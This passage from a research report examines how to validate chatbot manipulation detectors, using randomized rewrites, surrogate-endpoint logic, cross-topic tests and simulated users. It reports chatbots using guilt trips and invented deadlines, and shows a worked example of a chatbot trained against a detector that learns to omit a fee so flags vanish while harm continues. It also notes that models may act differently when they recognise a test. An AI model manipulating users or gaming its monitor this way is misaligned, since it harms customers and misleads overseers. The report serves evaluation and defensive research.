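1. Fix the criterion. An independent adviser could rank the bank's accounts for each customer, based on her stated needs, before she talks with the chatbot. The study then counts how many people choose an account other than the top-ranked one.
2. Fix the detector. Researchers save the exact model and prompt, set the score above which a reply counts as flagged, and write down which results would count as failure.
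3. Score each reply before the user answers it. A detector that reads the whole conversation might come across "Done, I've opened it" and raise its score for the earlier reply. It would then be reporting the outcome, and its apparent accuracy would be worthless.
4. Randomize which version people receive.
5. Run the final test on new people and new conversations. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector, none of which has any relation to users' choices. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

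Researchers may be able to use attitudes or intentions as the criterion instead of behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The difference in persuasiveness between versions was very similar in direction and size whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. So if an original reply changes people's intentions more than its rewrite does, it will probably also change their behaviour more. The finding doesn't extend to wellbeing, or to whether people made a good choice.

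### Sending half the users a rewrite

The chatbot drafts a reply, and the detector scores it before anyone sees it. If the score is above the threshold, a second language model writes a plain version, and the software randomly picks which of the two to show the user. The random choice keeps an effective tactic from looking useless merely because the chatbot presses harder on people who resist.

Conversations often contain several flagged replies. The simplest approach is to assign each person once, at the first flag, and give the rewrite group plain versions from then on. Researchers should then sort people by the score of that first flagged reply, because later scores depend on which version people received. For example, a guilt trip can annoy a customer, which may lead to more guilt trips.

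In a hypothetical study, 12,000 of the bank's customers receive at least one flagged reply. Each of three score bands contains 4,000 of them, and half of each band gets the rewrite.

| Score of first flagged reply | Chose a worse account: original | Chose a worse account: rewrite | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–59 | 60% | 59% | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| 60–79 | 50% | 46% | 4 (1 to 7) |
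| 80–100 | 40% | 31% | 9 (6 to 12) |

The last column shows that the tactics led a net 9 in every 100 customers in the top band to a worse account, compared with about 1 in the bottom band. The difference is 8 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 12. An ordinary chat log would show only the "original" column, where people who received the highest-scoring replies chose a worse account least often. A researcher with only the logs would therefore find a negative correlation instead and might dismiss the detector.

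With a different detector, the rates of bad choices might be 40%, 50% and 60% for the originals, and 37%, 47% and 57% for the rewrites. The detector's scores would correlate well with bad choices. But removing the tactic lowers the rate by 3 points in every band, so the tactic does no more damage in a reply that scores 90 than in one that scores 50. The bank could still use this detector's flags to find replies worth rewriting, but not its scores to decide which replies to rewrite first.

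Random assignment makes the comparison within each row of the table fair, but the rows contain different people. The chatbot might send its highest-scoring replies to customers who know little about savings, and any tactic would work on them. The table would still show that high scores identify the conversations where tactics do the most damage, but not that high-scoring wording has a stronger effect than low-scoring wording when the same people read both. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people in the top band to the original reply, a softened version or a plain one, and see whether the effect falls along with the score.

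The table also doesn't show what the detector misses. To find out, researchers could put a random sample of unflagged replies through the same process. The rewriting model would need its own instructions to remove any pressure or misleading emphasis, because the detector's list would give it nothing to remove.

### When the rewrite changes more than the tactic

Presenting the same information without the tactic is often hard. If the bank's offer does end at midnight, the rewrite has to state the deadline plainly, or customers in that group will lose a fact they need. If the chatbot invented the deadline, the rewrite has to drop it, and the study then measures the combined effect of the false claim and the pressure. Someone therefore has to check the facts before deciding what counts as the same information.

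Language models asked to rewrite a message neutrally tend to make other changes too. The rewrite might add "you may want to compare other banks", which is a new argument against the account and would make the tactic's effect look larger than it was. It might also be half as long, or drop the question at the end. In the companion-app experiments, a reply that left something unanswered may have kept people chatting for that reason alone. A chatbot that suddenly turns flat after ten warm messages might also put people off, whichever tactic the rewrite removes.

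Some of these problems are easy to check for. Raters who don't know which version they have can list the factual claims in each, and researchers can compare the lists, along with each version's length and number of questions. Researchers should also run the detector on the rewrites to confirm that the tactic is gone.

A better safeguard is a third group that receives a paraphrase with the tactic left in. Suppose 40% of people choose a worse account after the original, 37% after the paraphrase and 31% after the plain rewrite. Rewording alone then accounts for 3 of the 9 points, and removing the tactic accounts for the other 6. This works only if the paraphrase and the plain rewrite are otherwise similar, so the researchers still have to compare them.

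### Why it is easier to justify removing a tactic

Akbulut and colleagues told a chatbot to manipulate people, so they had to keep the stakes low. The rewrite experiment adds no manipulation, because the original group gets the reply the chatbot would have sent anyway and everyone else gets a plainer one. Researchers could therefore run it on a working service, where people are deciding about their own savings.

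The study would raise ethical problems because the company would knowingly send messages that its own detector had flagged. That is hard to defend once there is good evidence that they do damage. An independent group should review the results as they come in and stop the study if the harm becomes clear. Some replies, such as one urging a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, shouldn't go to anybody, so the software would always replace them. As a result, the study couldn't measure how well the detector ranks the most dangerous messages.

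Consent is also difficult, because users who know that the study is about guilt trips will look out for them. Researchers could tell people beforehand only that the wording of replies will vary, and explain the rest afterwards.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is as large as they assume. At the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

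(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. To tell 55% from 60%, this gives 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group and 3,060 in all.

For a correlation, the total number of people needed is about (2.8 ÷ *r*)² + 3 when *r* is small. Detecting *r* = 0.05 takes about 3,140 people. This is close to the total for detecting a difference between 55% and 60%, because that difference is a correlation of about 0.05 when half of the people get each version.

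Smaller effects require much larger samples. Distinguishing 55% from 57% takes about 9,700 people per group. Researchers should plan for effects of this size, because *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* found small average differences across 1,149 studies.

Those figures are for finding out whether removing a tactic has any effect. Validating a score requires comparing the effects in two score bands, and each effect is already a difference between two uncertain percentages. With the same number of people in each group, the difference between two effects has twice the variance of a single effect, so each group has to be twice as large. There are also four groups instead of two, so detecting a 5-point gap between the effects takes about 12,200 people, four times the original 3,060. Detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about 49,000.

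All of these people must have received a flagged reply. At the goal-only chatbot's flag rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations contain a flag, so researchers would need about 8,300 conversations to get 3,060 people. They would need about 62,000 if a more ordinary chatbot had 1% of its replies flagged. A large AI company has that many conversations in a short time. A university group would probably have to recruit people for tasks that tend to produce flags.

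### What the score adds

Even a score that tracks effects may be unnecessary if simpler measures predict them just as well. Psychologists call what a measure adds beyond the information already available its incremental validity. A manipulation score should improve on predictions made from message length, topic, the amount of information in the reply and the person's starting view, which are all easier to measure or at least to interpret.

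Suppose removing tactics lowers harmful choices by 6 points for high-scoring replies and 3 points for low-scoring ones. That looks like a success for the detector. But when the researchers separate long replies from short ones, they find this:

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the tactic in short replies | 2 points | 2 points |
| Effect of the tactic in long replies | 7 points | 7 points |
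| Share of replies that are long | 20% | 80% |

The high-scoring replies had larger effects only because more of them were long (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6). Among replies of similar length, the score doesn't predict the size of the effect, so the bank could get the same result by counting words.

To test whether the detector's score improves prediction, researchers fit one model that predicts the effect of the rewrite from length, topic, information and starting view, and another that also includes the score. They then compare the two models' predictions on new conversations. Researchers can't observe the effect on each person, so they have to compare groups. If a model predicts well, the gap between originals and rewrites should be larger among people with large predicted effects than among people with small ones.

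Information is probably the most important of these rival explanations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade largely by supplying facts and claims, and a reply with more claims also has more room for tactics. Researchers should count the claims in the original reply and ask for the person's opinion before the chat.

### Can people's judgment replace the experiment?

Asking people how persuasive each message seems and treating their answers as the criterion would be far cheaper. Health campaigns often choose messages this way, by showing several drafts to members of the intended audience and using the highest-rated one.

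In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages where researchers had measured both how persuasive people rated each message and how persuasive it actually was. The message that people rated as more persuasive was the more effective one in only 58% of the comparisons, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings by rating and by effect was −0.05.

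*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis, seems to point the other way. It reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. O'Keefe answers that such correlations compare people, whereas a campaign has to choose between messages.

Two invented anti-smoking adverts show how the results can differ. Of the smokers who see advert A, 70% find it convincing, and 20% of those people quit, compared with 5% of the rest. Overall, 15.5% quit. Only 50% find advert B convincing, but 30% of them quit, compared with 10% of the rest, for a total of 20%. With both adverts, people who were convinced are more likely to quit, yet the advert with the better ratings is less effective. A smoker who already plans to quit may be more inclined to agree with any anti-smoking advert,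 so her rating may reflect that plan more than the advert's effect on her.

O'Keefe's raters judged persuasiveness, whereas a detector looks for specific tactics, so the 58% doesn't carry over directly. But a detector's developer can make the same mistake about correlations by finding that users who receive more flagged messages from one chatbot are more likely to change their minds, then concluding that chatbots with more flagged messages change more minds. A developer who wants to use scores to choose between two versions of a chatbot needs evidence from many pairs of versions.

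### A lesson from heart drugs

Medicine has used surrogates for decades, and some work well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of blood pressure. Patients can't feel the effect of lowering it, but trials had shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug only has to lower blood pressure.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack looked just as promising as a surrogate, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress them. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomized only the 1,727 whose irregular heartbeats were suppressed by one of the drugs, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After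 an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

Irregular heartbeats did correlate with death, but that correlation didn't show what would happen when a drug removed them. Similarly, *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* reports that treating brittle bones with fluoride increased bone density, but fractures also increased. A company that trains its chatbot to produce fewer flagged tactics faces a similar problem. If the training also makes the chatbot better at choosing which facts to leave out, flags could fall while more customers pick the wrong account.

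A treatment can also work without changing the surrogate. Ellenberg describes a drug for a rare immune disease that protected patients against serious infections but didn't change the laboratory markers. Similarly, the bank might prevent many bad choices by having its chatbot state the withdrawal fee in every conversation, but a count of flagged tactics wouldn't show the improvement.

### Prentice's conditions

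In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects a surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). Researchers usually check this with four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis. The table applies these conditions to the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The treatment is the instruction to use tactics, the surrogate is the rate of flagged replies, and the outcome is a strengthened belief.

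| Condition | Result in the policy experiments |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the outcome | Not shown: 56.2% with the instruction, 55.1% without |
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Met: 30.3% of replies flagged with the instruction, 8.8% without |
| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | Mixed: positive for some tactics, negative for others |
| Adjusting for the surrogate removes the treatment's effect on the outcome | Not testable, because there is no clear effect to remove |

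A good surrogate should not change greatly when the outcome shows no clear change. The health experiments meet the first condition, but they have no tactic counts, so we can't tell whether they meet the other three.

The rewrite experiment can test the first two conditions well but the fourth only poorly. Adjusting for the tactic count means comparing people in different groups who received the same number of tactics, and the rewrite leaves hardly any such people because it removes the tactics from one group. To test the fourth condition, researchers need treatments that change the number of tactics without eliminating them, such as two versions of a chatbot whose tactic counts overlap.

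Meeting all four conditions still wouldn't establish a detector's criterion validity. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the conditions do not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, loneliness might lead a user both to receive more clingy messages and to become dependent on the chatbot. The fourth condition is also too easy to meet in a small study, where almost any effect is non-significant after adjustment.

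Later methods therefore use many trials to test separately whether patients with better surrogate results also have better outcomes, and whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. According to guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which Weir and Taylor quote, an association among patients is not enough. O'Keefe makes essentially the same point about ratings.

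For a detector, this would mean repeating the randomized comparison with perhaps 20 pairs of chatbot versions and plotting each pair's difference in flag rate against its difference in harmful choices. If the points lay close to a line, researchers could also calculate what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate (here the flag rate) that would justify expecting a change in the outcome. If that threshold were a drop of 15 percentage points, for example, a developer who had cut the flag rate by 5 would have no grounds for claiming an improvement in users' choices.

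### Combining several early measures

An intervention can easily change a single surrogate without changing the outcome it is used to predict. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses clicks on an advert to predict sales. Clicks predict sales well when the adverts are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website makes the prediction less vulnerable to this error.

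Their method combines several early measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome:

surrogate index = expected long-term outcome, given a person's early measures and characteristics before treatment

Researchers estimate the formula from older data that include the long-term outcome. They then apply it to everyone in a new experiment and compare the average index in the two groups. Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Using employment, earnings and benefits records from only the first six quarters, they produced estimates close to the effects over nine years. For average employment, the standard errors were 35% smaller than those of estimates made with the long-term data.

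A bank could use the index to predict how many customers will have lost money a year later. Suppose its past records show that choosing a worse account raises the chance of a loss by 30 percentage points, and that each flagged reply goes with another 1 point. In a new experiment, rewriting lowers the share of people who choose a worse account by 5 points and removes two flagged replies per person. The predicted fall in losses is

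0.30 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5 points

More than half of that prediction comes from the flag count. If flags correlate with losses only because inexperienced customers receive more flags and also lose more money, removing the flags has no effect of its own, and the true benefit is 1.5 points.

Athey and colleagues state three assumptions that would exclude errors like this one.

- Unconfoundedness: nothing unmeasured influences both which version people receive and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
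- Surrogacy: among people with the same early measures and characteristics, which version they received tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. This fails if the rewrites also make customers trust the bank less, for instance, and nobody measures trust. It can also fail if something unmeasured, such as inexperience, affects both the early measures and the losses.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. This is doubtful for tactic counts once a developer has trained a chatbot to avoid flags, because the remaining flags may no longer mean what they did.

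*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the index can be badly wrong when hidden factors influence both the early and late measures. For example, a change to an online service could raise short-term engagement, which is normally associated with people staying, but still cause more people to leave in the long run.

Researchers can't test these assumptions when the treatment and the long-term outcome are in separate datasets. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched the real long-term results of several experiments. Even established methods need such checks, since surrogate indices underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations in nine long-running development economics trials.

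An index like this could include a detector's score alongside measures of what people believed and chose. The score would be worth including if it brought the index's predictions closer to the long-term effects measured in experiments that the index had not used. Testing this requires researchers to follow the participants in at least a few rewrite experiments for long enough to see whether the losses occur.

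## Does a validation carry over to other topics, people and models?

Suppose the bank runs the rewrite experiment on its savings chatbot and the detector passes, because rewriting high-scoring replies prevents more bad choices than rewriting low-scoring ones. The bank then wants to use the same scores for its mortgage chatbot, for its customers in India and for next year's version of the model. The savings result gives the bank some reason to think the scores will work in those cases too, but it hasn't tested them there.

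A detector responds to wording, but the effect of that wording also depends on the reader and the decision. An invented deadline might push 9 in every 100 savings customers into a worse account but only 1 in every 100 mortgage customers into a worse loan, because most mortgage customers talk to a broker first. The detector could still give both replies the same score, since they could be almost identical. This is why the testing Standards tie validity to a particular use of the scores. The same detector can have criterion validity for savings advice but not for mortgage advice.

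The correlation can also change when the effect of the wording doesn't. Suppose scores correlate with belief change at 0.30 across conversations with many different chatbots. The bank's own chatbot is more uniform, so its scores are only half as spread out. If each extra point still goes with the same change in belief, and nothing else differs, the correlation falls to

0.30 × 0.5 ÷ √(1 − 0.30² + 0.30² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.16

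A validation study should therefore report the change in outcome per point of the score as well as the correlation.

### Finance, policy and health

Akbulut and colleagues used the same model for all three topics, but the results varied widely. The table shows how many people strengthened their beliefs after reading the cards or talking with the chatbot prompted to use the tactics.

| Subject | Cards | Tactic-prompted chatbot | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
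|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16.8% | 49.1% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Public policy | 46.8% | 56.2% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Health | 57.7% | 58.7% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

In every subject, between 49% and 59% of the chatbot's users strengthened their beliefs. The odds ratios range from a large effect for finance to no clear effect for health, mostly because the figures in the card column vary.

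The health cards may have been more engaging to read. People saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three unfavourable reviews of the other, written in the voice of ordinary users. One fictional reviewer of a sleeping tablet reported being "out cold in 15 minutes". The finance cards had the same balance but were written in the style of analysts, with points about inflation and diversification.

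If the cards in every subject had done as well as the policy cards, the odds ratios would have been about 1.1 for finance, 1.5 for policy and 1.6 for health, which reverses the order. These estimates aren't better than the original ones, because beliefs about investments may be harder to shift with any reading material. A group that read nothing would have shown how many people changed their minds anyway. Comparing the two chatbots with each other doesn't depend on the cards, and it gives another order, with the largest difference in health and the smallest in policy.

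These results show how badly a detector's score from one subject could mislead if applied to another. If 30% of the tactic-prompted chatbot's replies had been flagged in each subject, the same score would have corresponded to an advantage over the cards of 32 points in finance, 9 in policy and 1 in health. This is not a direct test of a detector, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

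### India, Britain and the United States

Akbulut and colleagues also compared countries. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take the actions offered, such as donating or paying for a trial. A detector that predicted belief change in Britain might therefore be poor at predicting what people do in India.

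The comparisons don't show that the chatbot had different effects in different countries, because they pool everyone, including the people who only read cards. In an invented example, 40% of Indians and 10% of Britons donate after reading cards, and 46% and 16% donate after talking with a chatbot. The chatbot raises the donation rate by 6 points in both countries, even though the rates differ by 30 points between them.

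The tasks also differed between countries. British participants considered tax breaks for private schools, high-speed rail or facial recognition, and only the facial recognition question also appeared in the American experiment. Indian participants chose between Indian funds, which had larger gains and losses than the funds used in the other two countries. Some of the differences between countries may therefore be due to the tasks.

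Researchers could use the existing data to compare the chatbot's advantage over the cards across countries, but the estimates would be imprecise. Each country had roughly 400 people per group, so a comparison of petition signing between two countries would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in the chatbot's effect. With all three countries combined, that effect was only 5 to 7 points.

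### Models that manipulate in one task and not another

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether a model with few flags in one test also has few in the next. It used six models in six environments, with 13,590 scenarios in total. No people took part, so the results concern the models' conduct and not its effects on users.

The environments included a negotiation in which a model could overstate how much it valued a resource, a debate in which it argued for a false claim, and a sale in which it could hide a product's defects. In each, the researchers varied the instructions, the reward for manipulating, and how hard it was to succeed honestly.

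They then ranked the six models from most to least manipulative in each of the first five environments. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree, averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of environments. Four of the ten correlations were negative, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sale.

With only six models, each individual correlation is very uncertain. The correlation between debate and sale was −0.54, but two unrelated rankings would give a value at least that far from zero about 30% of the time. The average correlation is more informative because it would probably be well above zero if the models had a strong general tendency to manipulate.

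The environments also used different measures. In the sale, the score was the share of answers that were false or misleading. In the debate, it depended on whether the jurors' beliefs moved at least 10 points towards the false claim, which measures success as well as conduct. In a game about a shared fund, it was the share of its tokens that the model kept for itself. These differences may explain part of the disagreement between the rankings, which might be more consistent if a single detector were applied to all six environments.

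The factors that made models manipulate more also varied by task. When models could misrepresent facts, as in the sale, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most. When they could misrepresent what they would do or act against others' interests, instructions and rewards mattered more. The researchers predicted that the sixth environment, in which models sorted someone's email under a hidden order to suppress certain messages, would fit the second pattern, and it did for all six models. A developer who varied only the instructions could therefore miss most of the manipulation in a sales task.

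These results are a problem even for a detector with good criterion validity. The bank could know exactly how much harm each flagged reply does and still be unable to estimate the harm from its mortgage chatbot by counting flags in savings conversations.

The detector may also work less well on text from another model. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) describes a system for reducing sycophancy. Its classifier looks for fixed word patterns, and the system makes the chatbot more cautious when a conversation seems risky. The developers built the classifier on conversations with Claude. In conversations with Google's Gemini, its scores stayed low and the system rarely added the extra caution. The Gemini conversations may have been less risky, but the paper recommends adapting the classifier to each model.

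### Can simulated users replace people?

Repeating a validation for every topic, country and model would be expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to play the user. Akbulut and colleagues used both simulated users and recruited people for the policy questions, so the flag rates for the two groups can be compared directly.

| Share of replies flagged | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
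| Tactic-prompted chatbot | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Goal-only chatbot | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulations ranked the two chatbots correctly, but the rates of flagged replies were more than twice as high as with real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between how real and simulated users converse. A company could use simulated users to learn which of two versions produces more flagged replies, but not to estimate how many its customers will see.

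Simulated users can also only help validate a detector if they change their beliefs as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this for individual participants in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view.

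Five of the six models showed no overall bias, but their average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people also changed their views more often than real people did, and by smaller amounts. For example, if two people in ten move by two points and the simulation moves four by one point, the average change is 0.4 in both cases, but the simulation doubles the number of people who changed their minds.

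The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. This is a more serious problem for a detector, because validating it on simulated users works only if those users respond to the same messages as people do. Without the participants' real starting views, the models couldn't predict their final views at all. Pohl and colleagues warn that long simulations may therefore drift away from human behaviour, because each round starts from the beliefs the previous round produced.

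Some of the errors involve manipulation tactics. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with members of an online forum who state whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Tests with simulated users might therefore underestimate the effect of appeals to guilt and fear, and the usefulness of a detector that flags them.

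Better simulators may be possible. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people after each chatbot message how strongly they believed a claim. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view. The researchers built a simulator that tracks several linked beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge gave it 81.3 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared with 80.0 for real participants and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing the same role.

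That comparison used 50 conversations of each kind, and the judge's standard for human behaviour may be wrong. But the study also found that the choice of simulator affected which chatbots looked most persuasive. A detector could therefore pass validation with one simulator and fail with another, and we would need data from people to know which result to trust.

### What ImpactBench measures

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used simulated users on a much larger scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. ImpactBench, released in October 2026, has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric specifies a helpful behaviour for a chatbot to show or a harmful one to avoid, such as undermining the user's other relationships.

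Every metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, for a total of 4,854. The researchers ran all of them on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, with private instructions to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna read each transcript and decided whether the behaviour was present. The models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

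Because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures, these figures don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, as the researchers point out. The ten models may also have behaved differently because they recognised the test.

The paper already reports a first round of expert validation, though its overview describes validation of a subset of conversations as future work. Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the metrics, and the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed less with one another on some metrics, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.12 to 0.54 on the four that several of them rated. In 20 of 33 assessments, they thought the example conversations tested the metric adequately.

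This review improves the evidence for label agreement and the choice of test cases. But more expert review wouldn't link the scores to human outcomes, because the experts read conversations with no human user. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure "behavioral proxies", and that passing a metric on agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous.

To link the scores to outcomes, researchers could start with the metrics on emotional dependence and check whether a model's results with simulated users match its behavior with real ones. They could then randomly assign people to chatbots with high or low scores for several weeks and measure their dependence with a questionnaire. The study would need many more models or versions than the ten in the benchmark, because with ten, a correlation between scores and average outcomes would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically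 significant.

Some metrics would also need revising first. On one, models avoided encouraging the user to continue or resume the conversation only 1.7% of the time. When almost every conversation fails this test, it can't distinguish chatbots that make people dependent from those that don't.

### Training a chatbot to avoid flags

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on measures such as autonomy and dependence to further train the chatbot. That may improve the chatbot, but it can also mean that the scores no longer reflect what happens to users.

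In a simplified example, the bank trains its chatbot by giving it 10 points whenever a customer opens an account, and later subtracts 4 points for each flagged reply. The chatbot can choose among three replies. The last two columns show the average reward.

| Reply | Customers who open the account | Flagged | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the terms | 30% | No | 3.0 | 3.0 |
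| Invents a deadline | 50% | Yes | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves out the withdrawal fee | 45% | No | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Before the penalty, training favours the invented deadline. Afterwards, it favours leaving out the fee, so the flag rate drops from 100% to zero while the share of customers who open the account falls only from 50% to 45%. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the detector doesn't flag omissions. The chatbot might also learn to imply a deadline in words that the detector misses.

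A validation done before this training would now mislead the bank, because replies that score zero now leave out a fee instead of giving a complete answer. If the unflagged replies in that study gave all the terms, the bank would expect removing the flags to lower openings by 20 points, four times the actual fall.

The outcome depends on what else the training rewards. If the bank rewarded accurate and complete answers instead of new accounts, replacing one form of pressure with another would not increase the chatbot's reward, and the penalty might remove the tactic without another taking its place.

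None of the studies described here trained a chatbot against a manipulation detector and then measured its effects on users, so how often this happens in practice is unknown. The closest evidence is the policy comparison by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the goal-only chatbot was flagged less than a third as often but strengthened almost as many beliefs. However, the researchers produced that difference with instructions, and training might work differently. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to persuade, the models became more persuasive largely by supplying information, which a tactic detector would mostly miss.

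A developer can reduce the risk by keeping a second detector, with a different list of tactics, out of the training. If the first detector raises fewer flags after training but the second doesn't, the chatbot has probably learned to avoid the first detector. But both detectors might miss the omitted fee, so the developer also has to compare the choices of users randomly assigned to the old and new versions of the chatbot.

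### When to validate again

Some changes call for a new study of users, while a cheaper check may be enough for others.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The detector gets a new prompt, model or threshold | Rescore the replies from the original experiment and see whether high scores still go with larger effects |
| The chatbot gets a new model or new instructions | Have people read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies, and measure outcomes again if the kinds of influence have changed |
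| The developer uses flags in training or to choose between versions | Measure outcomes again before presenting a lower flag rate as a benefit to users |
| The chatbot moves to a new topic, country or age group | Measure outcomes in the new setting |

Rescoring old replies with a new detector takes little work because the researchers already know what the users chose. But if the original experiment rewrote only the replies that the old detector flagged, it can't show the effect of tactics that only the new one finds.

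Users can also change while the software stays the same. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had completed a short training exercise on how language models work had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI agents. If an agent would otherwise persuade half of its users, that reduction would lower the share to about 37%. As people learn more about chatbots, a flagged reply may therefore do less damage than it did in the original study, but the detector's scores would not reflect the change.

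A company can catch such gradual changes by keeping a small version of the rewrite experiment running. If a service has 250,000 conversations with flagged replies a year, enrolling 5% of them would provide 12,500 people, assuming one conversation each. That is about enough to detect a 5-point gap between the effects of high-scoring and low-scoring replies.
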